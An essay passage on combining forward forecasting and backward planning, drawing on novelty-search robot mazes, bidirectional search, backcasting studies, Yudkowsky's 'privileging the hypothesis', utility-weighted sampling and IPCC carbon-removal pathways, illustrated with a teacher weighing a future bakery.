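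The versions differed only in how they scored the robots. In one, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In another, called novelty search, it scored higher the farther it finished from the 15 nearest finishing points among those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots. In a third, the scores were random.

Both mazes had dead ends where robots could get close to the goal but not reach it. In the hard maze, the route to the goal also passed through places much farther from it. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze.

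| Maze | Scored on novelty | Scored on closeness to the goal | Scored at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tried |

(The paper gives the 3 as a 4 in one place.) On the medium maze, scoring on closeness always worked eventually, but it took about 56,000 attempts on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search. On the hard maze, scoring on closeness did no better than random scoring, because the program kept breeding from robots stuck in the dead ends.

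The main result seems solid. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved the medium maze in 49 of 50 runs and the hard one in 48. On two harder mazes it succeeded in 39 and 24 runs. Lehman and Stanley also evolved two-legged walking robots. Those evolved with novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those scored on distance. Early robots all fell over, so scoring on distance favoured the ones that fell farthest, and falling far is a poor starting point for walking.

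Lehman and Stanley concluded from results like these that the steps to an ambitious goal seldom resemble it. They compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, in which you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less a measure of closeness to it helps you choose a direction. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they extend the idea to culture with the example of rock and roll, which came from jazz and blues though nobody in the early twentieth century was trying to invent it. This example is weaker than the maze. Since nobody was looking for rock and roll, its arrival shows that people can find something good without aiming at it, but not that they would have found a particular thing they wanted.

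### From robots to people

The experiment didn't test backchaining. A backchainer with a map of the maze would start at the goal, trace the corridor back, and see that the robot had to move away from the goal first. The program had no map and only measured straight-line distance to the goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that the maze is a metaphor for search, not a path-planning problem. Its dead ends stand for partial solutions that look good and lead nowhere. The result therefore counts against choosing each step by how much it resembles the target. The schoolteacher might take a job at a bakery counter because it feels closer to owning a bakery, even though a year of bookkeeping would teach her more of what she needs.

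It also didn't test forward-chaining, because novelty search looks for whatever hasn't happened yet, regardless of how probable or good it is. If anything, it gives less weight to the usual outcomes. It does share with the chess argument the idea that useful progress needn't be towards a particular ending.

The robots also differ greatly from a person in how many attempts they get and how much a failure matters. A successful run of novelty search on the hard maze took about 35,000 attempts, and each failure had almost no consequences. The teacher might manage four or five careers. The comparison works better for a whole society, in which many people try different things and others can build on whatever turns out to be useful.

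Novelty search almost always failed when two of the maze's outer walls were removed, because robots could then score well by wandering into empty space in slightly different directions. Most lives are more like this open maze, since there are many new ways to spend a decade and few lead anywhere in particular. Scoring robots on their closeness to the goal also failed in the open maze, so the result doesn't support fixing on a goal. Lehman and Stanley warn readers against concluding that novelty search is "better", and suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using a conventional objective to improve it.

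### When the likely future is the wrong place to start

The first objection to starting from likely futures is that people easily mistake what is familiar for what is likely, as most American energy forecasters did before 1973. Hanson made a similar mistake about AI despite his careful method. Based on the rate of past progress, he expected AI written as ordinary software to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reported that Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, when AI researchers estimated about 50 years. AI has since advanced far faster than he expected, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

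Forecasters also miss things that nobody has seen before. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* gives the example of the "ChatGPT moment", when a chatbot suddenly brought AI to wide public attention. The post argues that people could have foreseen such a moment between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two earlier language models, but that not everyone did. It concedes that forecasters sometimes have to wait for events to show where a trend is going, which is reasonable if they can still act afterwards.

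Starting only from the likely futures is a poor policy for disasters. In the earlier table of four futures, the forward-chainer stopped after A and B. If the 1% future, D, were a catastrophe worth −10,000 points instead of a success worth 100, it would contribute −100 points and bring the total down from 25.9 to −75.1. She would miss this if she again stopped after B. She could examine futures in order of probability multiplied by stakes, but she would first have to look at the unlikely ones to learn their stakes, so she would no longer be starting only from what is likely.

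A third danger is that planners treat the default future as settled. Lovins accused energy planners of this, and Hanson is open to the same charge. When Fitch suggested that humans might write contracts requiring ems to leave Earth after about a year and a half, Hanson replied that it was "just not going to work". He then compared people who worry about being pushed aside by ems to farmers who worried about industry. He may be right about the contracts, but a forecast of what happens if nobody acts can't show that action would fail. The Future of Life Institute's reviewer asked whether this was the future we wanted or we were just following a path, unable to change direction.

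Hanson's answer rests on his view, reported in The Politic's *Robin Hanson, One [Futurist] to Rule Them All*, that futurists too often see the future as hard to foresee when they should see it as hard to influence. If he is right, planners lose little by taking the likely future as given and preparing for it. If people can influence the future more than he thinks, planners also need to forecast what would happen if people tried. Hanson wrote that his book offered only the "nearest beginnings" of that kind of analysis.

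## The case for using both in a set order

A forward-chainer can estimate probabilities fairly well and still never think of a good future that is unlikely. A backchainer may find that future and a route to it, but she can't tell from the route how likely she is to get there. Some planners therefore use both methods, forecasting to estimate probabilities and working backward to find routes. This only helps if they keep the two tasks separate. The schoolteacher mixes them up if she decides that the bakery is likely because her plan for it is so clear, or that she doesn't really want it because it is unlikely.

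### Searching from both ends

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea, called bidirectional search. A program searches forward from the start and backward from the goal, and stops when the two searches meet.

Suppose there are ten options at every step and the goal is six steps away. A program that tries everything from the start reaches 10 states after one step, 100 after two and a million after six, or 1,111,111 in total, counting the start. Two searches that go three steps each visit 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 states apiece, or 2,222 in total. The NUS lecture slides *Solving problems by searching* give the same total. In general, with b options per step and d steps, one search visits roughly b^d states and two visit roughly 2 × b^(d/2).

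This saving assumes that the program knows the goal and can work through the steps in reverse. It also assumes about ten ways into each state, and a checkmate has far more. Kaindl and Kainz explain in *Bidirectional Heuristic Search Reconsidered* that the steps themselves needn't be reversible, as long as the program can work out which states lead to a given one. A driver can't go the wrong way down a one-way street, but she can still work out which streets lead to her destination. Similarly, the teacher can't easily undo a lease, but she can ask what usually comes before one.

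A vague goal like "a life I would enjoy" causes more trouble, because it covers thousands of different futures and she can't work back from all of them.

The two searches also have to meet. artint.info's *More Sophisticated Search*, a textbook chapter, warns that they will probably miss each other if each follows one path as deep as it will go. The teacher could plan back from the bakery to a job in a kitchen, and forward from her classroom to head of department, and end up with two plans that don't connect. She would need to consider several paths from each end.

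Even when the searches meet, the first route they find may be a poor one. In 1971 the computer scientist Ira Pohl found that searching from both ends did worse than searching from one when the program had a rule of thumb for estimating distances. For years researchers blamed this on the two searches passing each other. Kaindl and Kainz showed that the searches did meet, and that most of the program's work came afterwards, in looking for a better route and then proving that there wasn't one. Their own versions of two-way search beat one-way search on some difficult problems. A planner who has just found a chain from today to her target likewise has much to do before she knows that it is the best chain. She also doesn't know how probable it is, since these programs look for routes whose steps always work.

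### When people predict backward

People also seem to choose a direction partly to save effort. The emoji experiments mentioned earlier, from Sharp and Eldar's *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (2024), were six preregistered studies with 1,299 participants. Participants got no feedback while choosing actions, so they had to rely on what they had already learned about which emojis led to which. The researchers designed the questions so that predicting forward would lead to different choices from predicting backward.

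Sharp and Eldar mainly varied the ratio of past to future states. In what they call a divergent environment, two starting emojis can lead to any of six later ones, so a person who works back from the rewarded emoji has only two starting points to consider. Participants tended to predict backward in divergent environments and forward in convergent ones, which have more starting states than later ones, including when they needed two actions to reach the reward.

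The backward method favours common starting points. *Publisher Correction* (2024) gives a base rate of 69% for one starting emoji, a trident, and 31% for another, a planet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trident leads to the reward 50% of the time and the planet 80% of the time. The planet is the better choice, but the trident comes up so often that it precedes about 58% of the rewards (0.69 × 0.5 = 0.345, against 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.248). Someone who asks only what usually comes before the reward will choose the trident. To correct this, she has to divide by how often each emoji comes up, which brings her back to comparing how reliably each one leads to the reward.

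These experiments tested efficiency. They don't show whether starting from a desirable future makes people overrate its chances. The researchers inferred the direction of reasoning from participants' choices, and every participant wanted the reward, so there was no comparison with people who had nothing to gain. The teacher's situation looks divergent, since she has a few options this autumn and a great many possible lives at forty. That gives her some reason to work backward, but unlike the participants, she hasn't had many trials to learn which choices lead to which outcomes.

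The experiments didn't test using both directions in a set order, either. *Why people predict backward or forward* leaves open whether people predict in both directions at once and let the results compete. Sharp told Medical Xpress, in *Humans employ forward and backward prediction strategies adaptively in different situations* (2024), that it was unclear whether people learn both kinds of prediction and pick one later or work out which takes less effort while they are still learning.

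### Forecast first, and work back only if the forecast falls short

In futures studies, the simplest rule for combining the methods is to forecast first, then backcast if present trends lead somewhere bad. It comes from Höjer and Mattsson's *Determinism and backcasting in future studies* (2000), which criticised transport forecasters for treating past patterns as laws, such as the idea that people always spend about the same time travelling each day. Like Dreborg, Höjer and Mattsson preferred backcasting when trends lead somewhere bad, but they concluded that backcasters need forecasts to find out where trends lead.

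Their procedure has four steps. The planners set a target, then check whether present trends, perhaps with some adjustment, would reach it. If so, they don't need a full backcast. If not, they describe futures that would meet the target, and finally examine how feasible those futures are and what might lead to them.

Åkerman and Höjer (2005), in *How much transport can the climate stand?*, applied this to Swedish transport. They estimated how much energy the world could use in 2050 while keeping carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million. Divided equally among nine billion people, this came to 13.9 megawatt-hours each. They allotted a third of that to transport, which set a target of 4.6 megawatt-hours per person, compared with the 12.5 that Swedes were using.

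They then forecast that better technology would roughly halve the energy needed per kilometre, but that the amount of transport would about double. *Backcasting and Sustainable transport scenarios for 2050* (2015), a lecture from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, puts the result at 11.7 megawatt-hours, far above the target. The forecast also helped them see what to change. With the new technology and the amount of transport Swedes had in 2000, energy use would come close to the target, so they needed a future in which people travelled about as much as in 2000. In the one they described, Swedes travelled a third more for leisure but drove half as much in cities, and cities had little need for new main roads.

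This example shows how the two methods can help each other, but the rule depends on an accurate forecast. If the forecast is too pessimistic, the planners do some unnecessary work, but if it is too optimistic, they skip the backcast and find out years later that they needed it.

Åkerman and Höjer also treat the target as non-negotiable. They accept that planners may judge every future that meets it unrealistic, and think this would be worth knowing. A fixed target makes sense for a limit on carbon dioxide, but the teacher can give up on the bakery, so she also needs to know how likely it is and what else she could do with the time.

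### Testing a plan against several futures

A single forecast is a weak test of a forty-year plan. Kok and colleagues used four scenarios in their workshops on Europe's fresh water, where participants first wrote stories about Europe up to 2050. In Economy First, markets dominate. In Fortress Europe, the continent closes its borders after a series of crises. In Policy Rules, Europe relies on government, and in Sustainability Eventually, it slowly shifts to local, greener ways of living.

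The participants then took one goal, the sustainable management, supply and use of water, and split into four groups to work back from it. Each group had to treat one of the stories as fixed. It listed the obstacles and opportunities in that story, then the milestones and actions that would lead to the goal. Finally, participants and researchers looked for "robust" elements, which would hold up in all four stories.

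The groups produced 243 obstacles, opportunities, milestones and actions, from which the researchers drew 15 robust elements. Many were vague. "Technology", for example, appeared in every plan but meant something different each time. Two of the 15 were obstacles, namely lack of money and weak government. Only raising public awareness appeared in all three analyses that looked for robust elements. Of the 13 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 85% were satisfied with the scenarios and 54% with the strategies.

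van Vliet and Kok (2013), in *Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies*, report on the same method in ten smaller regions, where groups produced 130 strategies and identified 59 robust ones. At Lake Peipsi in Estonia, participants couldn't find any way to get phosphorus down to the level they had chosen, so the exercise exposed a target that was too ambitious. Two other groups worked back within only one scenario, partly for lack of time and partly because they considered Sustainability Eventually the only desirable one. That defeats the purpose, because a plan that works only in a world the planner likes hasn't had much of a test.

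van Vliet and Kok say that the combination led to more surprising strategies than either method would have alone. They may be right, but no group used only one method for comparison, and the questionnaires measured what people thought of the workshops, not what later happened to the water.

Looking only for robust actions has a drawback too, because it can rule out better ones. The four scenarios have no probabilities, so an action that works in three likely futures but fails in a very unlikely one doesn't count as robust. For the teacher, saving money would count as robust and a baking course might not, even if the course was the better choice.

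### A working order

A planner could combine these methods in five steps:

1. Write down the likely futures and the target's prior. The teacher describes the three or four lives she will most probably be leading at forty. She then names the bakery and writes down her credence in it, once for doing nothing and once for making a serious effort (one in a thousand and one in ten, in the earlier example). She does this before she has a plan.
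2. List rival targets. If what she wants is to work with her hands and be her own boss, she might also consider a market stall, a catering business or a cookery school.
3. Work backward. She takes the two or three best targets, asks what would have to happen first, and continues until she reaches something she could do this year. She then checks each plan against the likely futures from the first step. Would it survive a rise in rents, or a second child?
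4. Have someone else estimate the probabilities. She gives the plans to someone who knows the trade and doesn't mind which one she picks. She asks how likely each is to succeed, and keeps her own figures to herself until she has the answer.
5. State in advance what would lead you to drop the target. For example, she might give up on the bakery if she has saved less than half the deposit by thirty-four, or if she dislikes the work after six months of Saturdays in a kitchen.

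The evidence for these steps is uneven. Working backward has experimental support, but only as a way to save effort when there are many possible endings. The water workshops and the Swedish transport study show that people can check a backward plan against forecasts and scenarios and sometimes find a problem, but they don't show that such plans turn out better.

Listing rivals is a reasonable response to the known problem of stopping at the first option that seems good enough. Students often did this when adding up sums of money in the experiment by Caplin and his colleagues, but nobody tested whether making a list first would have helped. KTH also advises backcasters to describe more than one future that meets the target, because people disagree about which futures are attractive.

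Writing down the prior first and asking an outsider are precautions against wishful thinking. How useful they are depends on what experiments show about whether wanting or imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. The water workshops provide slight evidence that it does, because the same people wrote the scenarios and the plans, and the plan for Economy First was more optimistic than the scenario it was supposed to fit. But the plans were more pessimistic than the scenarios about whether Europe would meet its own water rules, so the errors went in both directions.

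van Vliet and Kok actually recommend having the same people do both, so that they know the scenarios well. This needn't conflict with asking an outsider. The teacher can write the scenarios and the plans herself and leave only the probabilities to someone else.

The case for deciding in advance when to quit also rests on reasoning alone. Planners have similar devices. Kok and colleagues mention "signposts", which are signs of which scenario the world is heading towards, and van Vliet and Kok describe a method by Haasnoot and colleagues in which each action has a sell-by date. None of these studies tested whether people stick to such conditions once they set them, or compared the full sequence with backchaining or forward-chaining alone.

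### Whether forecasting first narrows the imagination

Someone who spends a week describing her likely futures may find it hard to think of any others. Backcasters have worried about this for decades, and Kok and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that when people want very large changes, it may be better to start with the backcast and skip the long exploration. In their workshops, scenarios that differed only partly from the present seemed the most useful to plan within.

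van Vliet and Kok lean the other way. They think that writing several scenarios first gets people used to the idea that the future could go differently, and may make them more creative when they work backward. ten Harmsen van der Beek, de Winter and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying transformative decisions*, combined forward exploration with backcasting to plan how river deltas and coasts could adapt to a changing climate. They report that the method helped to identify major decisions that went beyond small adjustments, and revealed where adaptation could do harm. So forecasting doesn't always shut out large changes, but none of these studies measured how many ideas people had with and without a forecast.

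The kind of forecast that comes first probably matters. A single line on a graph makes the future look settled in a way that four quite different stories don't. Before she forecasts anything, the teacher can also protect the idea of the bakery by writing it down in one sentence, along with any other life that appeals to her, however unlikely. She has to name a target before she can give it a prior anyway. Having the bakery in mind may colour her estimates a little, but a sentence is much less vivid than a finished plan with a shop layout and a name, and she can leave those details until she has written down the odds.

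## How much evidence should a future have before it gets attention?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Privileging the Hypothesis*, a 2009 post on LessWrong, that just raising a possibility can be a mistake, even if nobody asserts it. By that argument, writing down "own a bakery at forty" could be a mistake, even though the teacher hasn't claimed that it will happen.

Yudkowsky's example is a murder in Largeville, a town of a million people. There are no fingerprints or witnesses. A detective admits that the police have no idea who did it, then suggests they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, since it could have been him. This is reasonable if the detective has some evidence, such as an informant's tip that wouldn't be accepted in court. If he picked the name at random, he is wronging Mortimer, even though he hasn't accused him of anything. Yudkowsky called this error privileging the hypothesis.

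Picking suspects without evidence can lead people to misread real evidence when it arrives. Suppose three detectives each name someone they hate. Mortimer has brown hair, Frederick has black hair, and Helen is blonde. A witness then reports that the person leaving the alley had brown hair, and the police conclude that Mortimer did it. But if half the town has brown hair, the report only raises the chance that he is guilty from one in a million to about one in 500,000.

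### Counting the bits

Yudkowsky quantified this with a puzzle about a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A detector always beeps at the diamond and beeps at random at half the empty boxes, so each beep gives one bit of evidence. Each round of testing rules out half of the remaining empty boxes.

Narrowing a billion boxes to ten means dividing by 100 million, which takes about 27 rounds, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. Each of the ten boxes then has a one in ten chance of holding the diamond, or odds of 1 to 9. Three more bits would raise the odds for the right box to 8 to 9, just short of even, and a fourth would raise them to 16 to 9, or about a 64% chance. So about 27 of the 31 bits are needed to find ten boxes worth taking seriously, and only four to choose between them.

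In Largeville, a detective needs about 17 bits of evidence to narrow a million people down to ten suspects, and about 20 to bring one suspect to even odds of guilt. A detective who starts by suspecting Mortimer has skipped gathering most of that evidence.

One commenter on the post pointed out that testing Mortimer wouldn't make up for singling him out without evidence. As with the signs of Marfan syndrome, an improbable claim can still be improbable after a positive result. A forensic test that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people would flag about 10,000 residents of Largeville besides the killer.

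Futures can't be counted like boxes, but the same arithmetic applies to probabilities. The teacher had a one in a thousand chance of owning a bakery if she did nothing, so she would need about ten bits of evidence to reach even odds. How pleasant the bakery would be is not evidence that she will own it, because it would be just as pleasant whether or not she did.

Her wanting a bakery is different, because most people who own one wanted to. Suppose 90% of future bakery owners want a bakery ten years beforehand, compared with 3% of everyone else. Wanting one would then have a likelihood ratio of 30, or nearly five bits of evidence. But wanting a bakery predicts owning one mainly because people work for what they want, so she can't add those bits to an estimate that already assumes she will take the course and save money.

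Yudkowsky adds that each part of a complicated idea needs its own support, both before anyone raises the idea and before anyone believes it. If half of all bakeries have a café, a bakery with a café needs one more bit of evidence than a bakery alone. If one in eight of those overlooks a river, adding the river view takes another three bits. If the teacher's bakery has a one in a thousand chance, a bakery with a café overlooking a river has a one in 16,000 chance.

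### Looking without believing

Defenders of backchaining can accept all of this arithmetic. They reply that a future's value is a good reason to examine it but no reason to believe it will happen. Doctors make the same distinction when they test for a dangerous disease that the patient probably doesn't have.

Planning also differs from the murder case in two ways. Investigating Mortimer harms him, but the teacher can read about commercial ovens without harming anyone. The police only need to find out which possibility is true, while a planner also wants to know which ones she could make true, so she has to look at some that are currently unlikely.

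The reply only works if people can consider a future without starting to believe in it, and Yudkowsky doubts that they can. He writes that where there are many possible answers, "attention without evidence is more than halfway to belief without evidence". People tend to look for confirmation. They also treat any possibility they are thinking about as a serious candidate, so when a rival idea has a problem, they assume this one has become more likely.

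The count of bits doesn't prove this, because it measures how much evidence people should have before they take a possibility seriously, not how far their beliefs move when they consider it without any. A detective could think about Mortimer all afternoon and still put the chance that Mortimer is guilty at one in a million. It would take experiments, such as those on imagined events, to find out whether real detectives would do so, and the post doesn't report any.

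People may also have good reason to be swayed when someone raises a possibility. Another commenter gave the example of a warning not to touch a stove when it is red. The listener takes the warning seriously without testing it, because people don't usually give warnings at random. The other detectives would likewise assume that their colleague had some reason to mention Mortimer. That assumption is usually right, which is why a name picked at random is so misleading.

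The same thing could happen with a target future. If the teacher tells her sister she has been thinking about a bakery, her sister may assume she has found premises. The teacher can prevent this by saying she picked the bakery because she likes the idea. A government that publishes a vision of 2050 could likewise say whether it chose that future because it was likely or because it was attractive.

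### A fallacy or a hazard

The commenters also argued about whether privileging the hypothesis is a fallacy. One thought it was a bad idea only because of human biases, not a logical error in itself. Another insisted that it was a fallacy, because it means asserting a conclusion without enough evidence. A third answered that the detective hasn't asserted any conclusion, and that a perfectly rational investigator could work out how likely each resident was to be guilty, then check them in random order until he found the killer. Starting with Mortimer wouldn't distort his reasoning.

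The third commenter seems to be right about the reasoning, but this investigator would have to check half a million people on average. Even someone with no biases would be wasting an afternoon on Mortimer without a reason to pick him over the rest of the town. With futures, value can be such a reason, so an unlikely but wonderful future may deserve an afternoon when an equally unlikely, mediocre one doesn't.

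One commenter compared the problem to speech-recognition programs that have a fixed list of things a caller might say. When a caller says something else, the program matches it to the nearest item on the list, with far too much confidence. This error comes from the list being too short, not from wishful thinking. A planner who has thought of only three futures can make the same mistake by dividing 100% of the probability among them, so it helps to include a line for "something I haven't thought of".

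People who accept the rule can still disagree about who is breaking it. Yudkowsky's main target was a dispute in physics. He accused the computer scientist Scott Aaronson of privileging the idea that a quantum system "collapses" into a single outcome, even though the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome happens, needs no collapse. One commenter replied that nearly everyone had believed in a single world until recently, so the idea was hardly arbitrary. Another listed four other alternatives and argued that each had better support than many-worlds, which would mean that Yudkowsky was privileging a hypothesis himself.

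### Whether the question deserves the time

The 2013 post *Privileging the Question* extends the idea from answers to questions. Its examples are issues that fill American news, such as gun control. Someone could reason flawlessly about gun control for years without asking whether another question would be a better use of their time. The post suggests asking, "What do I plan on doing with an answer to this question?" It considers "nothing" a bad sign, except when the motive is curiosity.

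This test works well for target futures. The question "How likely am I to own a bakery at forty?" is worth the teacher's time if she would take the evening course at a 10% chance but skip it at 1%. If she would take the course anyway because she enjoys baking, she doesn't need the estimate yet.

Her question passes the test, but she might learn more by asking what she dislikes about teaching. Still, nobody has to find the most important question before starting work. One commenter recalled the programmer Richard Stallman saying that free software wasn't the most serious problem in the world, but was the one he was uniquely well placed to address. Being able to affect a future is a reason to look at it, as is the future's value, but neither is evidence that the future will happen.

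### Why a short list should include the extremes

A mathematical argument also supports letting value guide attention. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) works out which outcomes of a choice people should imagine when they have time for only a few.

One of their examples is Russian roulette with a six-round revolver, where surviving has a value of 1, for the thrill, and dying a value of minus one billion. Someone who imagines outcomes in proportion to how often they occur will think of surviving five times out of six, so if she imagines only one game, she will probably decide to play. To refuse at least 99.99% of the time, she would have to imagine 51 games. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, she would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of thinking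 of it.

Lieder and colleagues show that it is better to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its value is from the average:

share of attention ∝ probability × |value − average value|

With this rule, death is almost certain to be the first thing the player thinks of, and imagining one game is enough. But her sample is now deliberately unrepresentative, and she has to correct for that. When she averages the outcomes she has imagined, she weights each one by its true probability divided by its share of attention, so the outcomes she oversampled count for less. Lieder and colleagues call the whole procedure utility-weighted sampling. (The average value is what she is trying to find out, so in practice she has to start with a guess, such as how similar choices have turned out before.)

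The table applies the rule to the four futures from earlier, which had an average value of 25.9.

| Future | Probability | Value | Share of attention | Weight when averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20 | 36% | 1.69 |
| B | 30% | 40 | 43% | 0.71 |
| C | 9% | 10 | 14% | 0.63 |
| D | 1% | 100 | 7% | 0.13 |

D gets about seven times as much attention as its probability alone would give it. If the planner forgot to apply the weights, she would estimate D's chance at 7% and the average value at about 33. With the weights and enough samples, her estimates return to 1% and 25.9.

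This supports the reply that a future's value is a reason to consider it but not to think it likely, since the method lets value affect which futures come up and then removes that effect from the estimate. But it doesn't support starting with D, which still gets less attention than any of the others. The method also draws attention to terrible futures as readily as to wonderful ones.

When someone is choosing between two actions, the rule changes slightly. Only the difference between how the two would turn out matters, so a future that is equally good either way doesn't affect the choice, however good it is. The bakery therefore deserves the teacher's attention this autumn only if something she might do this autumn would affect it.

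The correction can also fail when the sample is very small. If the roulette player imagines only one game, in which she dies, she has no other outcome to weigh it against, so she values playing at minus one billion, about six times worse than the true average. She still makes the right choice about roulette, but the same error would badly mislead a planner who needs the probability for something else.

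People's estimates show a similar pattern. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each event on a list in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. Among the 78 who passed attention checks, the more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate how common it was (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated moving house by about half. News coverage may explain part of this, since newspapers report murders but not house moves.

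A more direct test gives less support to the idea that people sample this way. Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, ran two experiments with about 50 people each. Participants saw the prizes and probabilities of two gambles, spent two minutes typing outcomes as if playing the gambles repeatedly, and then chose one to play. They typed rare outcomes too often and common ones too seldom. But once the researchers controlled for probability, the size of the prize had no detectable effect on how often participants typed an outcome.

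In the second experiment, participants chose before and after this exercise, and their choices became riskier. For example, the share who preferred a 1% chance of £101 (and otherwise £1) to a certain £2 rose from 52% to 70%. The experiment had no control group that chose twice without the exercise, but people in an older study did so with the same gambles and showed no overall change. So utility-weighted sampling may be better as advice than as a description of what people do, and dwelling on a rare prize may make people keener to gamble on it.

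### What comes to mind

The teacher can only examine futures that occur to her, and the first ones that come to mind seem to be common and good. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, asked 100 people for the first number they thought of for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person might watch in a day. Other people gave either the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the first number fell between the average and the ideal.

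They then invented a hobby called "flubbing" so they could control what people knew about it. Each of 400 participants saw how many minutes 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants learned that flubbing was healthy and others that it was unhealthy, though both groups saw the same minutes. When asked for the first amount that came to mind, those who had learned it was healthy gave 60 minutes on average, and those who had learned it was unhealthy gave 34.

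Bear and colleagues compared two explanations. In the first, being common and being good each make an amount more likely to come to mind, so either is enough. In the second, the two multiply, so an amount has to be both fairly common and fairly good. The second explanation fitted the answers far better. In a further experiment, they replaced the health grades with an irrelevant detail, the altitude at which people flubbed, and this had less effect than information about health.

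If people think of possible lives the way they think of minutes of flubbing, neither an excellent but rare future nor a common but unpleasant one will readily come to mind. The teacher would think first of pleasant versions of teaching. That is a reason to deliberately write down some unlikely targets and some disasters. But flubbing is an invented hobby, so the finding may not apply to careers, and people planning their lives would presumably think for longer than people asked for the first number in their heads.

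The same experiment suggests that value also affects estimates. Participants who had learned that flubbing was healthy estimated that the average amount had been 49 minutes, while those who had learned that it was unhealthy estimated 41. They gave these estimates after saying what first came to mind, so the first answer may have pulled the second towards it. Either way, anyone who names an attractive target first and estimates its chances afterwards risks overestimating them.

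Everyday language may make this harder to notice. Bear and Knobe (2016) argue in *Normality* that people's idea of what is "normal" mixes what usually happens with what ought to happen. A planner who asks how things will "normally" turn out may therefore get a forecast that already includes some of her hopes.

### Carbon removal in climate pathways

Climate researchers have faced this problem on a much larger scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, used to rely on scenarios that ran forward from social and economic trends to emissions and then to warming. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes how the IPCC reversed this order after 2007. Modellers began with how strongly human activity would be heating the planet in 2100, then looked for ways to reach that point.

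The lowest end point was controversial. Experts had to choose between 2.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre, and only one group of modellers had found a pathway to 2.6. It combined deep cuts in emissions with a huge expansion of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Farmers would grow crops that take carbon dioxide out of the air, and power stations would burn the crops, capture the gas and bury it. Nobody had tried this on anything like the necessary scale, and the group itself doubted whether the pathway was technically feasible.

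Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving the pathway out would be "policy prescriptive", because scientists and politicians would then never consider that future. This is essentially the backchainer's reply, that a future can deserve study before anyone has shown it to be likely.

A committee then checked the pathway's assumptions, logic and calculations. Other modelling groups reproduced it, though they all relied on the same technology. The committee warned that the assumptions about energy technology and institutions would be "very challenging to achieve", but the pathway joined the official set. These checks showed that the pathway was consistent, but not how likely anyone was to build the technology.

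A few years later, *Duality in climate science* (Anderson, 2015) examined 400 scenarios in the IPCC's database that gave at least a 50% chance of staying within the 2°C limit. Of these, 344 (86%) assumed that the world would successfully remove carbon dioxide on a large scale. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, which hadn't happened. Yet the same year, *Two degree climate target not possible without 'negative emissions', scientists warn* (Pidcock, 2015) described capturing and storing carbon dioxide as a technology that didn't yet exist on a large scale.

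The figure of 344 is weak evidence about whether removal will work. The models are built to find low-cost ways to meet the target, and Beck and Mahony explain that once the price of carbon is high enough in a model, a cheaper technological solution is always available. Removal appeared so often because the target required it and it was an option in the models.

The assumption also made the target look much easier. According to Anderson, the IPCC said emissions should fall by 40–70% between 2010 and 2050, and to zero or below by 2100, at "manageable costs". He calculated that without removal, a 66% chance of staying within 2°C required ending all carbon emissions from energy by 2050, with emissions falling by about 10% a year by 2025.

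Beck and Mahony think IPCC pathways have a "world-making" power because they can turn a speculative technology into something politicians plan around. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim about attention, applied to institutions instead of individuals. But their paper interprets how the IPCC worked and doesn't measure what politicians believed. The modellers were also open about many of their assumptions, and policymakers, especially in the European Union, had been asking for a very low pathway. Carbon removal may have come to seem credible more because policymakers wanted to meet the target than because the pathways drew attention to the technology.

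Fuss, Canadell and colleagues had already warned in *Betting on negative emissions* (2014) that wide use of the technology in scenarios might become a "dangerous distraction". Anderson and Peters argued in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) that governments could fund research on it and perhaps even use it, but should plan their emission cuts on the premise that negative-emission technologies "will not work at scale". If removal then worked, countries would have cut emissions faster than they needed to, but if they relied on it and it failed, the carbon dioxide would already be in the air.

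## Does imagining or wanting a future make it seem likelier?

A future may come to look credible because people keep describing it or because they want it, as with carbon removal. Picturing the bakery and wanting it might each raise the teacher's estimate of its chances. These effects are separate and sometimes work against each other. Picturing losing her job should make it seem likelier, while dreading it might make it seem less likely.

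### Picturing an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they imagined, but this made no further difference.

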